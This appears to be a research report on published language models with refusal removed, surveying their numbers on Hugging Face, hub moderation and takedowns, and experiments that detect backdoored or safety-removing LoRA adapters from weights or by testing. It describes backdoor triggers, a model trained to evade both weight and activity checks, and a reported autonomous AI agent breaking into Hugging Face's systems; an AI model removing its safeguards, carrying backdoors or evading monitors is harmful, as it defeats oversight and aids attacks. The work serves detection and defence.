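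In late 2025, a program called Heretic made it possible to run abliteration, a method of removing a model's refusals, with a single command. Before then, publishers released about 89 original models with safety training removed each month. Over the next four and a half months, they released about 338 a month. More than half of the new models in early 2026 were made with Heretic.

The originals had an average of 2.4 compressed copies each, usually quantised versions. Three accounts made 52% of the copies. The largest published 2,905 and takes requests from users. One producer skews the average slightly, because its 192 originals had about 1,800 copies, or roughly nine each. Without that producer, the average falls to 1.9.

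10a Labs neither had people check GPT-5's classifications nor measured its error rate, so the totals are approximate. The totals also count repositories, so the same weights can be counted more than once.

Simpler counts also run into the thousands. Michigan Public's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026) reports more than 6,000 abliterated models on Hugging Face, up from about 600 in 2024. *Guardrail-Free AI Has Gone Mainstream, Fueling a New Era of Cybercrime*, from the security vendor ThreatDown, reports 6,644 models that their publishers advertised as free of guardrails, with more than 22 million downloads in 30 days. One person or program can download the same model many times, so the download figure is not a count of users.

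### Publishers who don't announce the removal

A search for labels misses models whose publishers removed refusal without mentioning it. To find some of these, Lin and colleagues recorded which models and datasets people had used to make 17,104 models. They then trained a classifier to use a model's description and its related models and datasets to infer whether it had safeguards. For example, one model's card did not mention safeguards but named a training dataset known to be toxic. When the researchers ran that model, it answered 93% of harmful questions.

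Lin and colleagues tested their classifier, which uses information about related models, on 2,436 models, half of them uncensored. It classified 99% correctly, compared with 74% for a keyword search of the models' descriptions and other metadata. The test probably overstates the accuracy of both methods, because the uncensored models were chosen from those that already had an "uncensored" tag or appeared in a directory of such models. If a publisher omitted the label, base model and training data, either method would have very little information to use. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that false or missing metadata limits their approach.

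A model's labels and related models predict its behaviour fairly well. Lin and colleagues tested 84 models they had identified as uncensored, which answered an average of 69% of harmful questions without a recognisable refusal. The 22 models identified as censored answered an average of 23% in this way.

Neither study would reliably find publishers who weakened refusal by accident, since they have nothing to announce.

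### How many of the models are adapters

10a Labs lists LoRA as one way to remove refusal but does not report how many of the repositories it counted contain adapters. Most of the repositories evidently hold full models, since about two-thirds are compressed copies in formats such as GGUF, which normally contain a complete model.

Lin and colleagues found that, of the 562 uncensored models whose publishers named a training method, 492 were trained with LoRA or QLoRA, a variant that trains the adapter on a quantised base model. But a publisher can train an adapter, merge it into the base model and upload only the merged model, so the 492 isn't a count of published adapters either.

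| | 10a Labs | Lin and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Period | January 2024 to March 2026 | March 2022 to July 2025 |
| Models included | Those whose refusal someone deliberately removed, and copies of them | Any without adequate safeguards, including some that never had safety training |
| Total | 12,360 repositories, including 178 datasets | 11,598 models |
| Compressed copies | 8,164 | 8,647 |
| Made with LoRA or QLoRA | Not reported | At least 492 |
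| Published as separate adapters | Not reported | Not reported |

The difference in definitions matters most when measuring popularity. The most downloaded model in Lin and colleagues' count, with almost 20 million downloads, is Mistral-7B-v0.1, a base model that never had safeguards to remove, so its downloads are weak evidence of demand for models with refusal removed.

The number of published safety-removing adapters is unknown. A future census could easily count them, because an adapter's repository contains thin matrices instead of a full set of weights. The counts of full models are still relevant, since people could distribute many of the same changes as adapters. Removing a single direction, for example, makes a rank-1 change to each affected weight matrix, which would fit in a very small LoRA adapter.

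### What people build with these models

10a Labs also found 1,643 applications on GitHub that use or recommend an uncensored model. It classed 411 (25%) as explicitly malicious, meaning their developers designed them for purposes such as hacking, fraud or writing malware. It classed the other 1,232 as ambiguous because they could serve legitimate or harmful purposes.

The ambiguous group is broad. General chatbots made up 37% of all the applications, while cybersecurity tools and document-processing programs made up 16% each. 10a Labs classed none of the applications as harmless, so even a program that only summarises contracts could count as ambiguous. The 75% figure therefore doesn't measure suspected misuse.

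Lin and colleagues reviewed a smaller set of 229 GitHub applications by hand and classed 14 (6%) as malicious, all for sexual role-play or storytelling. They thought most of the others had benign purposes. The two studies differed in how they collected applications and defined malice, which could explain much of the gap between 6% and 25%. Neither percentage measures how many people use the malicious applications or how much harm they do.

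### Hugging Face's rules and what it removed

Hugging Face's content policy restricts content "designed to disrupt, damage, or gain unauthorized access to systems or devices", according to ConductAtlas' *Prohibited Content Categories Including ML-Specific Restrictions*. The policy dates from April 2025, and ConductAtlas had recorded no change to it by October 21, 2026.

Lin and colleagues treat uploading any uncensored model as a violation of the policy. The quoted clause supports a narrower reading, because it concerns what a publisher designed the content to do, and someone can remove a model's refusals without intending to help anyone break into a computer. Hugging Face could still act against such models, since another clause that ConductAtlas reproduces lets it moderate further types of content as machine learning advances.

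In a Transformer article on how the company applies these rules, *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, the journalist Chris Stokel-Walker (2026) reported that in July the hub hosted more than 6,500 models with tags such as "abliterated", "uncensored" or "heretic". In early October, Hugging Face removed a version of the powerful open model GLM-5.3 whose publisher had explicitly marketed it for offensive cyber operations.

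Much similar material remained available. The same publisher still offered another abliterated GLM-5.3, which it claimed refused only 7.5% of harmful requests. Users had to accept conditions before downloading it. Another publisher described its version as built for offensive cybersecurity, and the model's creators claimed to have tested it by generating working ransomware. Hugging Face did not respond when Stokel-Walker asked why it had removed one model marketed for cyberattacks and not others.

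One possible explanation is that somebody reported the first model. Lin and colleagues found that Hugging Face's moderators relied on user reports instead of searching for uncensored models. If so, enforcement depends partly on which models users report.

Enforcing the policy according to how publishers market their models also lets the publisher of a banned model upload it again with a blander description. Moderators then have less information for judging the model, and so do users who would have avoided it after reading the original description.

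### Filtering by label

A company can automatically reject most models that are openly labelled as having no refusals. Before the company loads an adapter, a short program could search the adapter's name, tags and model card for words such as "abliterated" and "uncensored". It could run the same check on the base model and any datasets that the card lists. These checks take a fraction of a second and don't require running the model.

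Such a filter would catch an honestly labelled adapter like Dana's, and a copy without the warning if it still named a labelled parent. It has almost no downside for users who don't want adapters that remove safety training.

The filter shouldn't reject a model just because its description mentions harmful content. Lin and colleagues' classifier wrongly flagged Llama-3.2-1B, which has had safety training, because its description included a disclaimer about the risks of its output. A company could automatically reject models with specific tags and have a person review vaguer matches.

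Only 1,916 (16.5%) of the uncensored models that Lin and colleagues found had Hugging Face's "Not For All Audiences" tag. They take the tag to mean that a model was found to violate the content policy. Going by Hugging Face's instructions, it seems to mean less than that, since anyone can propose adding the tag to a model card and the model's authors decide whether to accept it. Visitors to a tagged repository see a warning that they can click past. A filter that relied on this tag alone would have missed about five-sixths of the models.

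Hubs depend on descriptions for image models too. *Detecting CSAM Text-to-Image LoRAs From Weights* (2026) notes that hubs typically moderate adapters using model cards, tags, user reports and inspection of outputs. Model cards and tags work only if the publisher is honest, and user reports only if somebody notices a problem.

### The dispute over hosting

People who defend these models argue that safety training often blocks legitimate work. Hugging Face had this problem in July 2026, when an autonomous AI agent broke into its systems. According to The Stack, its security team first tried to analyse the attack with leading commercial models, whose guardrails "cannot distinguish an incident responder from an attacker". OpenMined's *Hugging Face had to leave the commercial APIs* explains that the logs were full of malicious commands, which those safeguards are meant to block. The team then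 ran GLM-5.2 on its own computers to work through more than 17,000 logs.

The incident is good evidence that over-refusal can hinder defenders. It's weaker evidence for hosting models with safety training removed, because GLM-5.2, an ordinary open model, was sufficient.

Some security testing needs a model that behaves badly. SC Media's *Abliteration.ai launches service for uncensored AI models* describes a company that sells access to such models so that defenders can reproduce harmful behaviour and test their systems against it. Customers can add their own guardrails, but the company had not yet introduced robust identity checks, so it would have trouble telling defenders from attackers. Researchers also use uncensored models. Lin and colleagues, for example, compiled harmful questions and the models' answers into a benchmark for future safety research.

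Critics worry more about who else can download the models. Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity expert at the University of Surrey, told Stokel-Walker that the collection is "a natural magnet for the bad guys". Lin and colleagues found 32 underground forum listings involving uncensored models, including instructions for building cheap substitutes for commercial crime tools. The Combating Terrorism Center's *Guardrails Under Test* reports that abliterated models had almost no guardrails in a pilot test of terrorist misuse, and notes that nobody can recall weights after publication.

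Removing safety training also becomes more dangerous as the base models improve. Stokel-Walker cites research by Anthropic in which GLM-5.3 developed working exploits for known browser vulnerabilities in 12% of attempts. In a separate set of tests, the model complied with every harmful request when its safety restrictions were removed.

One objection to banning the models is that it would achieve little, because anyone can remove the refusals with Heretic. Woodward accepts that determined criminals could do this but thinks mass distribution is a separate problem.

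10a Labs' data give this view some support. The number of new GitHub applications using uncensored models rose from about 30 a month in mid-2024 to between 140 and 188 a month in late 2025. The increase began before Heretic appeared, at about the time that Ollama, a service for downloading and running models locally, was maturing. Ollama appears in the instructions for 43% of the applications, and direct downloads from Hugging Face appear in 14%. Timing alone can't establish the cause, but developers seem to choose models that are easy to install. A ban would probably inconvenience casual users much more than a capable attacker, who could remove a model's safety training with one command.

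### How GitHub treats dual-use code

Software platforms have a similar problem with programs that exploit known vulnerabilities, which can help a defender test a system or help a criminal attack it. Under its written rules for this dual-use code, GitHub allows people to publish exploits and malware for research and assumes that they mean well. It prohibits using the platform to directly support unlawful attacks, for example by delivering malware to victims.

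If attackers widely abuse a dual-use project, GitHub may restrict access to it, usually by requiring a login. It removes projects only as a last resort. It also recommends that publishers clearly describe any harmful content and provide a contact address.

GitHub treats npm as a place to install and run code rather than a place for research. This suggests that an exploit acceptable in a GitHub repository might not be acceptable as an npm package, which a developer could install by mistake or as a dependency.

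Researchers study models on Hugging Face, and ordinary programs automatically download weights from it. The hub could still separate the two uses by letting researchers request access to adapters that remove safety training while keeping those adapters out of rankings and automatic downloads. It already lists restricted access and lower visibility among the steps it considers for high-risk models.

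GitHub has a stricter policy for AI tools that create certain kinds of abusive material. It forbids projects that promote using language models to make child sexual abuse material or violent extremist propaganda, and it judges each project in context, including how its developers configure and market it. This gives moderators flexibility but, like Hugging Face's policy, also gives publishers a reason to tone down their descriptions.

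A hub could reduce that incentive by requiring publishers to label these models accurately and punishing those who omit the label. Users with legitimate reasons to want the models would lose little, and everyone else could filter them out. The rule would not satisfy critics who want the models removed, and the hub would need a way to catch publishers who broke it.

### Why copies survive a takedown

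Removing a repository from a hub stops downloads from that page, but anyone who already has the files can keep using them, convert them or upload them elsewhere. If Hugging Face had removed all 3,471 originals in the census, the 8,164 compressed copies would have remained.

The hub would remove more copies by acting against the accounts that make them. Removing the three largest accounts would still leave 3,959 copies, more than one per original on average. One of the three, Triangle104, has since disappeared from Hugging Face along with its models. 10a Labs states that Triangle104's 936 compressed models survive as downstream copies but doesn't trace where they went. Making compressed copies is largely automated, so other accounts could probably take over.

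Copies also spread to other platforms. Lin and colleagues searched five of them and found 3,826 of their 11,598 models (33%) on at least one, mostly OpenCSG and ModelScope. They searched for the original author and model names, so they would have missed renamed copies. OpenCSG and WiseModel promised improvements after the researchers contacted them, but Hugging Face can't enforce its own rules on any of the five.

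Advance warning of a ban can increase copying. The model-sharing site Civitai gave uploaders a short period before it deleted its models of real people, and 404 Media reports that the announcement sped up users' efforts to archive them.

Package registries rarely face resistance from users when they delete malware, because the people who installed it don't want it back. Adapters are especially easy to preserve because they are small, and merging one into a full model defeats both its signature and a hash blocklist.

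Hubs could find many of the copies by checking every model whose metadata lists a removed repository as its parent. Most publishers seem to fill in this field, since 10a Labs failed to identify the original base model for only 6.3% of its entries. But people who expect a takedown can leave it blank, and their copies would then look like any other unlabelled model.

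## Experiments that inspect adapter weights without running the model

A publisher can omit the loss of refusal from a model card, but the change must still be in the adapter's weights. Several research groups have searched adapter weights for signs of backdoors or harmful training, which is the closest counterpart to scanning a package's code without running it. Some of their detectors separated backdoored adapters from clean ones without error. Far fewer experiments concern loss of refusal, and detectors often failed when researchers tried them on a different base model or training method.

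### Measuring an update with singular values

For each matrix it changes, a LoRA adapter adds a correction proportional to BA, the product of its two thin matrices. A standard calculation called singular value decomposition splits BA into simple pieces:

BA = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + … + σᵣuᵣvᵣᵀ

Each piece responds to one direction v in the layer's input and adds a multiple of one direction u to the layer's output. The singular value σ is the strength of that response, and the pieces are ordered from strongest to weakest. A rank-16 adapter has at most 16 non-zero singular values per matrix, even if the matrix has millions of entries.

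Researchers usually reduce these values further, to a few features:

- The norm is the square root of the sum of the squared singular values. It measures the overall size of the change.
- The largest share is the biggest singular value divided by the sum of them all.
- Entropy is −Σ p ln p, where each p is one value's share of the sum. It is highest when all the values are equal.
- Stable rank is the sum of the squared values divided by the square of the biggest. It estimates how many pieces really matter.

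Suppose one rank-4 update has singular values (4, 1, 1, 1) and another has (2, 2, 2, 2).

| Feature | (4, 1, 1, 1) | (2, 2, 2, 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Norm | √19 ≈ 4.36 | √16 = 4 |
| Largest share | 4/7 ≈ 0.57 | 2/8 = 0.25 |
| Entropy | 1.15 | ln 4 ≈ 1.39 |
| Stable rank | 19/16 ≈ 1.19 | 16/4 = 4 |

The two updates are about the same size, but one piece dominates the first, while the second is spread evenly over four. Doubling every singular value would double the norm and leave the other three features unchanged. Someone can halve the unscaled norm without changing the adapted model by halving B and doubling the scaling factor α, so a screener should apply the scaling before measuring.

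Singular values also omit the directions u and v, which determine most of what the adapter does. For example, the updates BA and −BA have identical singular values. If adding a small BA weakens refusal, adding −BA would tend to strengthen it, but every feature in the table would be the same for both.

### A detector for backdoored adapters

According to the *PEFTGuard* paper (2024), its detector was the first that learned to recognise backdoored adapters from their parameters alone. *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone* (Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues, 2026) describes each adapter much more simply, with only 20 numbers, five for each of four attention matrices in one late layer. The five are the largest singular value, the norm, the largest share, the entropy and the kurtosis, which is high when a few entries of BA are far more extreme than the rest.

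They fitted a separate detector for each of three base models: Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, Qwen2.5-3B and Gemma-2-2B. For each model, they trained 100 poisoned adapters and 400 benign ones, using eight ordinary datasets for the benign adapters that covered tasks such as coding and arithmetic. Between 1% and 5% of the poisoned adapters' training examples contained a trigger, either the rare token "cf" or the phrase "Important update:". Each detector computes a weighted sum of the 20 features, using learned weights, and converts it to a score between 0 and 1.

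The researchers then tested each detector on 50 new benign adapters and 50 new poisoned ones. The detectors classified all 100 correctly on all three base models.

No single feature could have done this alone. A detector's AUC (area under the curve) is the probability that it scores a randomly chosen bad adapter higher than a randomly chosen good one. An AUC of 1.00 is perfect, 0.50 is no better than chance, and 0.00 means every good adapter scores higher than every bad one. The norm alone had an average AUC of 0.57 to 0.61 across the three models, while the largest share had 0.75 to 0.83. Kurtosis did best on Llama, at 0.98, but reached only 0.79 on Gemma.

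The test adapters were new but of the same kinds as the calibration adapters. The attack adapters used the same two triggers, and the benign ones came from four of the eight datasets used in calibration. The experiment therefore shows that the detector can recognise new examples of attacks it was fitted to, which is useful but easier than recognising an unfamiliar attack.

Fifty benign adapters are also too few to establish a low false positive rate. A detector that wrongly flags 5.8% of benign adapters would still have a 5% chance of making no mistakes on 50 of them (0.942⁵⁰ ≈ 0.05). A perfect score therefore rules out only false positive rates above about 5.8% at 95% confidence. The same calculation applies to the 50 poisoned adapters, so the detector could also miss almost 6% of poisoned adapters in general.

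A detector with a perfect test result could therefore still raise up to 58 false alarms a day at a hub that received 1,000 harmless adapters daily. To demonstrate a false-alarm rate below 0.1%, the strictest setting in the PyPI trial, researchers would need to test about 3,000 harmless adapters without a false alarm. The result would still apply only to adapters like the ones they tested.

### Why loss of refusal may look different

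Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues expected backdoors to be visible in the weights because a backdoor ties a simple trigger to a simple response, and one strong component of the update could be enough to do that. In one probe, they translated the strongest output direction of some Llama adapters into a ranked list of words. At 5% poisoning, words from the planted response, such as "HACK", ranked about fifth on average. At 1% poisoning, they were usually missing from the top 20, although the full detector still worked at that level.

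An adapter that removes refusal has no trigger, and its harmful answers needn't share a word. Training on compliant answers might spread the change over many pieces, as learning an ordinary task would. But the change could also be more concentrated than a backdoor's. Abliteration can make rank-1 changes, which have only one piece, so their largest share is 1 and their entropy is 0. Two adapters could therefore remove refusal equally well and score at opposite ends of both measures.

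The labels are also a problem. In the backdoor experiment, "benign" meant that the training data contained no trigger, and the study didn't test whether those adapters still refused harmful requests. Fifty of the 400 were trained on Dolly, the instruction dataset that badly damaged Qwen3-8B's safety in the experiment by Wang and colleagues. The adapters in the backdoor study changed only one layer, so they may have done little harm. But if any of them weakened refusal, the researchers trained their detector to classify it as benign.

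### Paul's experiment on harmful compliance

Paul (2026), in *Spectral Geometry of LoRA Adapters Encodes Training Objective and Predicts Harmful Compliance*, did measure whether adapted models answered harmful requests. Paul made 38 adapters for one model, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct:

- Ten "healthy" adapters learned from good replies in a public dataset of human preferences.
- Eight learned to prefer harmful replies to harmless ones.
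- Six learned to prefer unhelpful replies to helpful ones.
- Ten came from "steering". Paul calculated how the model's internal activity differed between contrasting prompts and wrote that difference into an adapter without any training. Six of these targeted refusal and four targeted flattery.
- Four were left over from a pilot study.

Paul trained the harmful and unhelpful groups with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model to favour one reply in a pair over the other, but swapped the labels so that the model favoured the worse reply. The features included norms, entropy and stable rank, plus a measure of how closely each adapter's strongest output directions matched those of a typical healthy adapter. These direction features mattered most, with about ten times the average weight of the entropy-like features and 30 times that of the norms.

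A classifier perfectly separated the healthy adapters from the others on a test set of 11. It also distinguished the harmful adapters from the unhelpful ones with an AUC of 1.00. The second result is more impressive because both groups used the same method and settings, although the test set had only five adapters.

Paul's comparison between healthy and harmful adapters has a serious weakness, because all the healthy adapters were trained to imitate example replies and all the harmful ones were trained with DPO. A classifier that recognised only the training method would have got the same perfect score. It might also have passed Dana's adapter as healthy, since she trained it to imitate example replies that included compliant answers to harmful questions.

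Paul then put 330 harmful requests to each adapted model and had a small safety model judge the replies. The average attack success rate was 11% for the healthy adapters, 15% for the unhelpful group and 27% for the harmful group. Across these 24 adapters, the classifier's scores had a rank correlation of 0.72 with attack success rates (1 would mean the same order, 0 no relationship).

The correlation of 0.72 between score and harm mostly reflects a split between two groups, with healthy adapters scoring around 0.001 and DPO adapters around 0.999. The unhelpful adapters scored as high as the harmful ones, even though their rate of answering harmful requests was only about 4 percentage points above that of the healthy adapters. A hub looking for models that comply with harmful requests would count most of the unhelpful group as false alarms.

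The harmful adapters were also fairly mild. Their attack success rate was 27%, far below the more than 90% that Li and colleagues reached by fine-tuning on harmful answers. Adapters that remove more of the safety training might be easier to detect from their weights, but we can't tell from Paul's data.

Within the harmful group, the norm of the update had a rank correlation of about 0.99 with compliance. Paul suggests identifying the type of training first and then using the norm to estimate how bad the result is. However, these adapters differed mainly in how long Paul trained them, from 50 to 2,000 steps, and longer training increased both the norm and compliance. An insurance adapter would also have a large norm after long training, so the norm is of little use until someone has established that the training was harmful.

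The classifier, trained on healthy and DPO adapters, failed completely on the steered ones. It rated every steered adapter as healthier than every DPO adapter, an AUC of 0.00. Paul concludes that a detector fitted to DPO is reliable only for DPO, and suggests a separate detector for each known method, plus a general check for unusual adapters. A hub would still need to know which method a publisher had used, and for most uploads its only source would be the publisher.

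The steered adapters were broken, though, so this failure doesn't show that the classifier would miss a working adapter made by steering. The model stopped producing coherent text at every steering strength Paul tried. The small safety model labelled 99% of this output unsafe, while GPT-4o judged none of 300 responses harmful. The experiment still shows that a badly abnormal adapter can get a reassuring score.

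### New base models, ranks and training recipes

A detector that works on one base model can fail on another. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* tested a detector that calculates how much the norms of all the corrections in an adapter vary, after adjusting for the size of each matrix. All the backdoors used the same trigger, and all the adapters had rank 16. The table compares this measure with the average norm.

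| Base model | Clean and backdoored adapters | AUC, variation in norm | AUC, average norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 4 and 30 | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 4 and 19 | 0.65 | 0.68 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 3 and 3 | 0.56 | 1.00 |

The result on the smallest Qwen model was perfect, but the lowest backdoored value was only about 1% above the highest clean value, a gap smaller than the range among the clean adapters. With no false alarms on just four clean adapters, the true false positive rate could still be as high as 53%, and the threshold came from those same four adapters.

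On the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, the clean and backdoored values overlapped. The random seed used in training changed the norms more than the backdoor did. The best of the 19 features had an AUC of 0.70. With the threshold high enough to pass all four clean adapters, that feature caught 9 of the 19 backdoored ones. More clean adapters would not help much, because they would probably widen the overlap.

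On Llama, the original feature was useless, but the average norm perfectly separated three adapters from three others. This is encouraging but weak evidence, because a meaningless feature would do the same, in one direction or the other, one time in ten, and the study had 19 features to choose from.

The right threshold also depends on the adapter's rank. On the smallest Qwen model, the threshold for rank-16 adapters caught no backdoored adapters at rank 8 and flagged every clean one at rank 32. This is easier to fix, since the adapter's configuration file lists its rank and a hub can use a different threshold for each rank. But covering 20 base models at five common ranks would take 100 thresholds, and setting each one with only 50 clean adapters would mean training 5,000 adapters. New base models would keep adding to that total, much as new malware forces developers to retrain package scanners.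 In the same study, the behavioural test used one threshold for all three base models.

The study's results also differ from those of Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues on which features best reveal a backdoor. On the smallest Qwen model, norms were the best features and most measures of concentration did poorly, whereas the other team found norms the weakest. The difference may come from which matrices and layers the adapters changed. The token-level study's adapters changed the attention and feed-forward matrices in every layer, and the feed-forward ones grew most under poisoning. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues' adapters changed only attention matrices, in a single layer. Paul's changed only two of the attention matrices. A detector that examines only a few matrices could miss a change in the others, so a hub would want one that covers the whole file.

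*PEFTGuard*, by contrast, reports that its learned detector worked without retraining on adapter types, ranks and backdoor attacks that were not in its training data. Those results cover only backdoors, so they don't establish that a detector would also transfer to loss of refusal.

One way to deal with harmless variation is to compare a suspect model with a clean twin. *SilentCall* (2026), a study of hidden tool-use backdoors in AI agents, did this with models of two sizes, training each twin with the same recipe and data, minus the poisoned half. The poisoned models moved further from the base model than their twins did, even after the same number of training steps. The distance alone would have meant little, because all fine-tuning moves the weights. A hub can't train a clean twin of a stranger's adapter unless it has the training data and knows which part to leave out.

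Researchers can also vary the training recipe so that a classifier can't use it as a shortcut. The UK AI Security Institute did this for image-model adapters in *Detecting CSAM Text-to-Image LoRAs From Weights*. The institute could not study the illegal material directly, so it used harmless stand-ins, such as the apparent age of people in ordinary portraits. It trained 957 adapters on seven kinds of subject, including birds and textures, with randomly chosen ranks, learning rates and optimisers. A classifier that used the strongest output direction in each matrix identified the subject with an average AUC of 0.976. The same directions were nearly useless for predicting the recipe, so the classifier must have relied on something else. Paul's experiment would have been more convincing with the same precaution.

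In that image study, output directions did better than singular values alone (0.98 against 0.96) and much better than norms (0.85). This fits Paul's finding that directions matter most. The study still needed a separate detector for each base model. Weight inspection also has an advantage in screening for illegal images, because running the adapter could itself produce the material. A hub can lawfully ask a text model some harmful questions and check whether it refuses, so the main advantage of weight inspection for detecting loss of refusal is that it saves computing time.

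### Reading the directions and watching them in use

Since directions are so informative, software might be able to describe in words what an adapter has learned. For *Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?*, Bulut (2026) wrote a program that lists on one page the words a weight change affects most. A language model reads the page and a short description of what the fine-tuning was supposed to do, then decides whether the fine-tuned model also does something suspicious. The backdoors in the study made a coding model send web requests to the wrong address.

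On fully fine-tuned versions of a small Gemma model, the reader flagged 40 of 47 backdoored models and 7 of 320 clean ones. Because there were so many clean models, Bulut could put an upper bound of 4.1% on the false positive rate, tighter than the bound from 50 adapters with no errors. When the description said that the change of address was intentional, the reader flagged only 1 of the 47 backdoored models. That could be useful for adapters that remove refusal, since some users want that change.

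The method flagged none of the 48 backdoored LoRA adapters. The same language model flagged 41 of them after reading a comparison of the base and adapted models' outputs, so the backdoors were present. Bulut had designed the page for full fine-tuning, and half of it was blank for these adapters because they didn't change the matrix that half describes. A better page might improve the results. But the method also caught only 2 of 16 full fine-tunes when another language model proposed the harmful changes. A harmful habit as broad as compliance would differ even more from the address changes the method was built to find.

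Zhong and Raghunathan (2025), in *Watch the Weights*, use the weights to decide what to monitor while a model is running. Their method, WeightWatch, subtracts the base model's weights from the fine-tuned model's and finds the 20 strongest output directions of the difference in each of two matrices per layer. It then runs ordinary conversations through the fine-tuned model and records the range of how strongly its activations align with each direction. It raises an alert if a later input falls outside that range. This is only partly a static check, since the alerts depend on running the model.

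Zhong and Raghunathan tested WeightWatch on five kinds of backdoored LoRA model that complied with harmful requests when a trigger was present. It flagged 97% to 100% of the triggered prompts for four kinds, but only 27% for the fifth, or 67% once the model had written its reply. False positive rates were below 0.5%. They think detection was poor for the fifth kind because its trigger words, "2024" and "OpenAI", were common in the ordinary conversations. Detection was much better with a different set of trigger words.

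That explanation suggests how the method could miss a general loss of refusal. A backdoor stands out because its trigger is rare. If a model complies with every harmful request, and the ordinary conversations include a few such requests, WeightWatch would record the compliance as part of the normal range. A hub also can't use WeightWatch to decide whether to accept a new upload until someone has run a lot of text through the model.

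The strongest directions can still help an auditor see what training changed. Zhong and Raghunathan ran a million conversations through three ordinary chat models and had a language model describe the text that aligned most and least with each direction. The descriptions mentioned refusal for 5.5% of the directions in Llama 3.1 8B and 1.6% in OLMo 7B. Adding refusal therefore seems to leave recognisable traces in weight changes, but Zhong and Raghunathan did not look for traces of removing it.

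### Public models with refusal removed

In *Has This Checkpoint Been Abliterated?*, Hurtado (2026) tested 57 uncensored models, most of them made by some form of abliteration, and 37 harmless derivatives, such as fine-tuned and merged models, all released by real publishers. These were complete models rather than adapters, so Hurtado recovered each one's weight change by subtracting a trusted copy of its base model.

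The weight feature is a matrix's largest squared singular value divided by the sum of its squared singular values, averaged over matrices in the middle layers. This ratio is the reciprocal of stable rank. Singular values of (4, 1, 1, 1) give 16/19, or 0.84, and (2, 2, 2, 2) give 0.25. Abliteration with a single direction should give a value close to 1.

On its own, this feature had an AUC of 0.90. With a threshold of 0.5, it caught 90% of the uncensored models and wrongly flagged 22% of the harmless ones. If 100 of every 10,000 uploads were uncensored, this threshold would catch 90 of them and raise about 2,180 false alarms, so 4% of alerts would be correct. With a threshold chosen on other model families, the feature caught 72% of the uncensored models and wrongly flagged 11% of the harmless ones. Adding a measurement of the model's internal activity raised detection to 90% at the same false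 positive rate, but taking that measurement requires running the model.

Hurtado also confirmed that the weight feature can't distinguish removing refusal from adding it. One model with extra refusal training scored the maximum of 1.0, even though it refused every harmful test request. None of the 37 harmless models had received this training, so the measured false positive rates are probably too low. A more specific weight check measured how much of each matrix's output along the base model's refusal direction had disappeared. Its balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on uncensored and harmless models, was 82% on unfamiliar model families, hardly better than the simpler feature's 81%.

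These thresholds would not carry over directly to LoRA adapters. A rank-1 adapter has only one singular value per matrix, so it always scores 1. A rank-2 adapter has two, and the square of the larger is at least half the total, so it scores at least 0.5. A threshold of 0.5 would flag every adapter of either rank, including harmless ones for insurance letters. In the AI Security Institute's sample of 63,288 published image adapters, 4.8% of those with a known rank were rank 2 or below.

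An adapter file already contains the weight change, which is one advantage over a complete model. To examine a merged model, a screener needs the original base model, and Hurtado found that the audit fails if a dishonest uploader chooses the model used for comparison. Hurtado recommends using a hash signed by the base model's publisher, which would make weight inspection more reliable.

A publisher who knows how the detector works can also train an adapter to evade it. Hurtado trained one small model that passed both the weight check and the activity check while giving unsafe answers to all 20 harmful test prompts. Neither Bulut nor Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues tested their detectors against deliberate evasion. *PEFTGuard* reports that its detector withstood several evasion attempts in tests on backdoored adapters. *W2T* (2026), a study of software that infers an adapter's abilities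 from its weights, recommends treating such tools as aids to analysis, not as definitive safety judgments.

Nobody appears to have published a test of a weight detector on safety-removing LoRA adapters from a public hub. Paul made the adapters in that experiment, and Hurtado's public models were complete models rather than adapters. A proper test would start by downloading adapters for several base models and running each one to check whether the model still refused harmful requests. The harmless group would need adapters with the same ranks and training methods as the harmful group, along with some that strengthen refusal. It would also need to be large, since zero false alarms on 300 harmless adapters would only show that the false positive rate was below about 1%.

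## Experiments that run the adapted model, and attempts to repair it

The most direct way to find out whether an adapter removes refusal is to load it on its base model and ask harmful questions. Dana's adapter passes every signature check and code scan, but it would fail this test almost at once. In the experiment by Li and colleagues, a similar mixture removed nearly all of its base model's refusals. Testing is harder if the adapter only weakens refusal, or if the publisher has hidden the harmful behaviour behind a trigger.

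### The direct test

A hub or a company could test an adapter like this:

1. Read the adapter's configuration file, download the base model it names and check that model's hash.
2. Put a fixed set of harmful requests to the base model alone and record its attack success rate.
3. Load the adapter and put the same requests to the adapted model, with the same settings.
4. Put a set of harmless requests to both models, including some that only sound dangerous, such as how to kill a frozen computer process.
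5. Compare the two models on both sets.

The comparison matters because base models differ in how often they refuse harmful requests. Li and colleagues tested two models, one of which refused only 82% of such requests before they changed it. If an adapted version of that model also complies with 18%, the adapter has probably done no harm.

The test includes harmless requests because a model that refuses everything would get a perfect score on the harmful ones. *A Granular Study of Safety Pretraining under Model Abliteration* (2025) describes such a test, with 100 prompts per model, half of them harmful. After abliteration, the small model SmolLM2 refused far fewer harmful prompts, while refusals of harmless prompts stayed low throughout. One version of the model, whose original training included several safety measures, still refused most harmful prompts. Knowing that someone tried to remove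 refusal is therefore not enough to tell whether they succeeded. Running the model also shows whether a change removed refusal or strengthened it, which Hurtado's weight feature could not do.

### How many prompts a test needs

Paul tested adapters with 330 harmful requests and found that healthy ones complied with 11% on average and harmful ones with 27%. If a base model and its adapted version complied at those rates, a test with 20 prompts would produce 2.2 and 5.4 compliant answers on average, and chance can easily hide a gap that small.

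The standard error of the difference between the two measured rates is

√[(0.11 × 0.89 + 0.27 × 0.73) / n]

where n is the number of prompts for each model. For 20 prompts this is about 12 percentage points, so the true gap of 16 points is only 1.3 standard errors. For 330 prompts the standard error is 3 points, and the gap is more than 5 standard errors.

The table shows what would happen if a hub flagged every adapter whose measured rate was more than 10 points above its base model's.

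| | 20 prompts per model | 330 prompts per model |
|---|---|---|
| Expected compliant answers, at 11% and 27% | 2.2 and 5.4 | 36 and 89 |
| Chance that the worse model ties or looks safer | 13% | Practically zero |
| Adapters with a true rate of 27% that the hub flags | 61% | About 97% |
| Unchanged adapters (still 11%) that it wrongly flags | 10% | Less than 0.01% |

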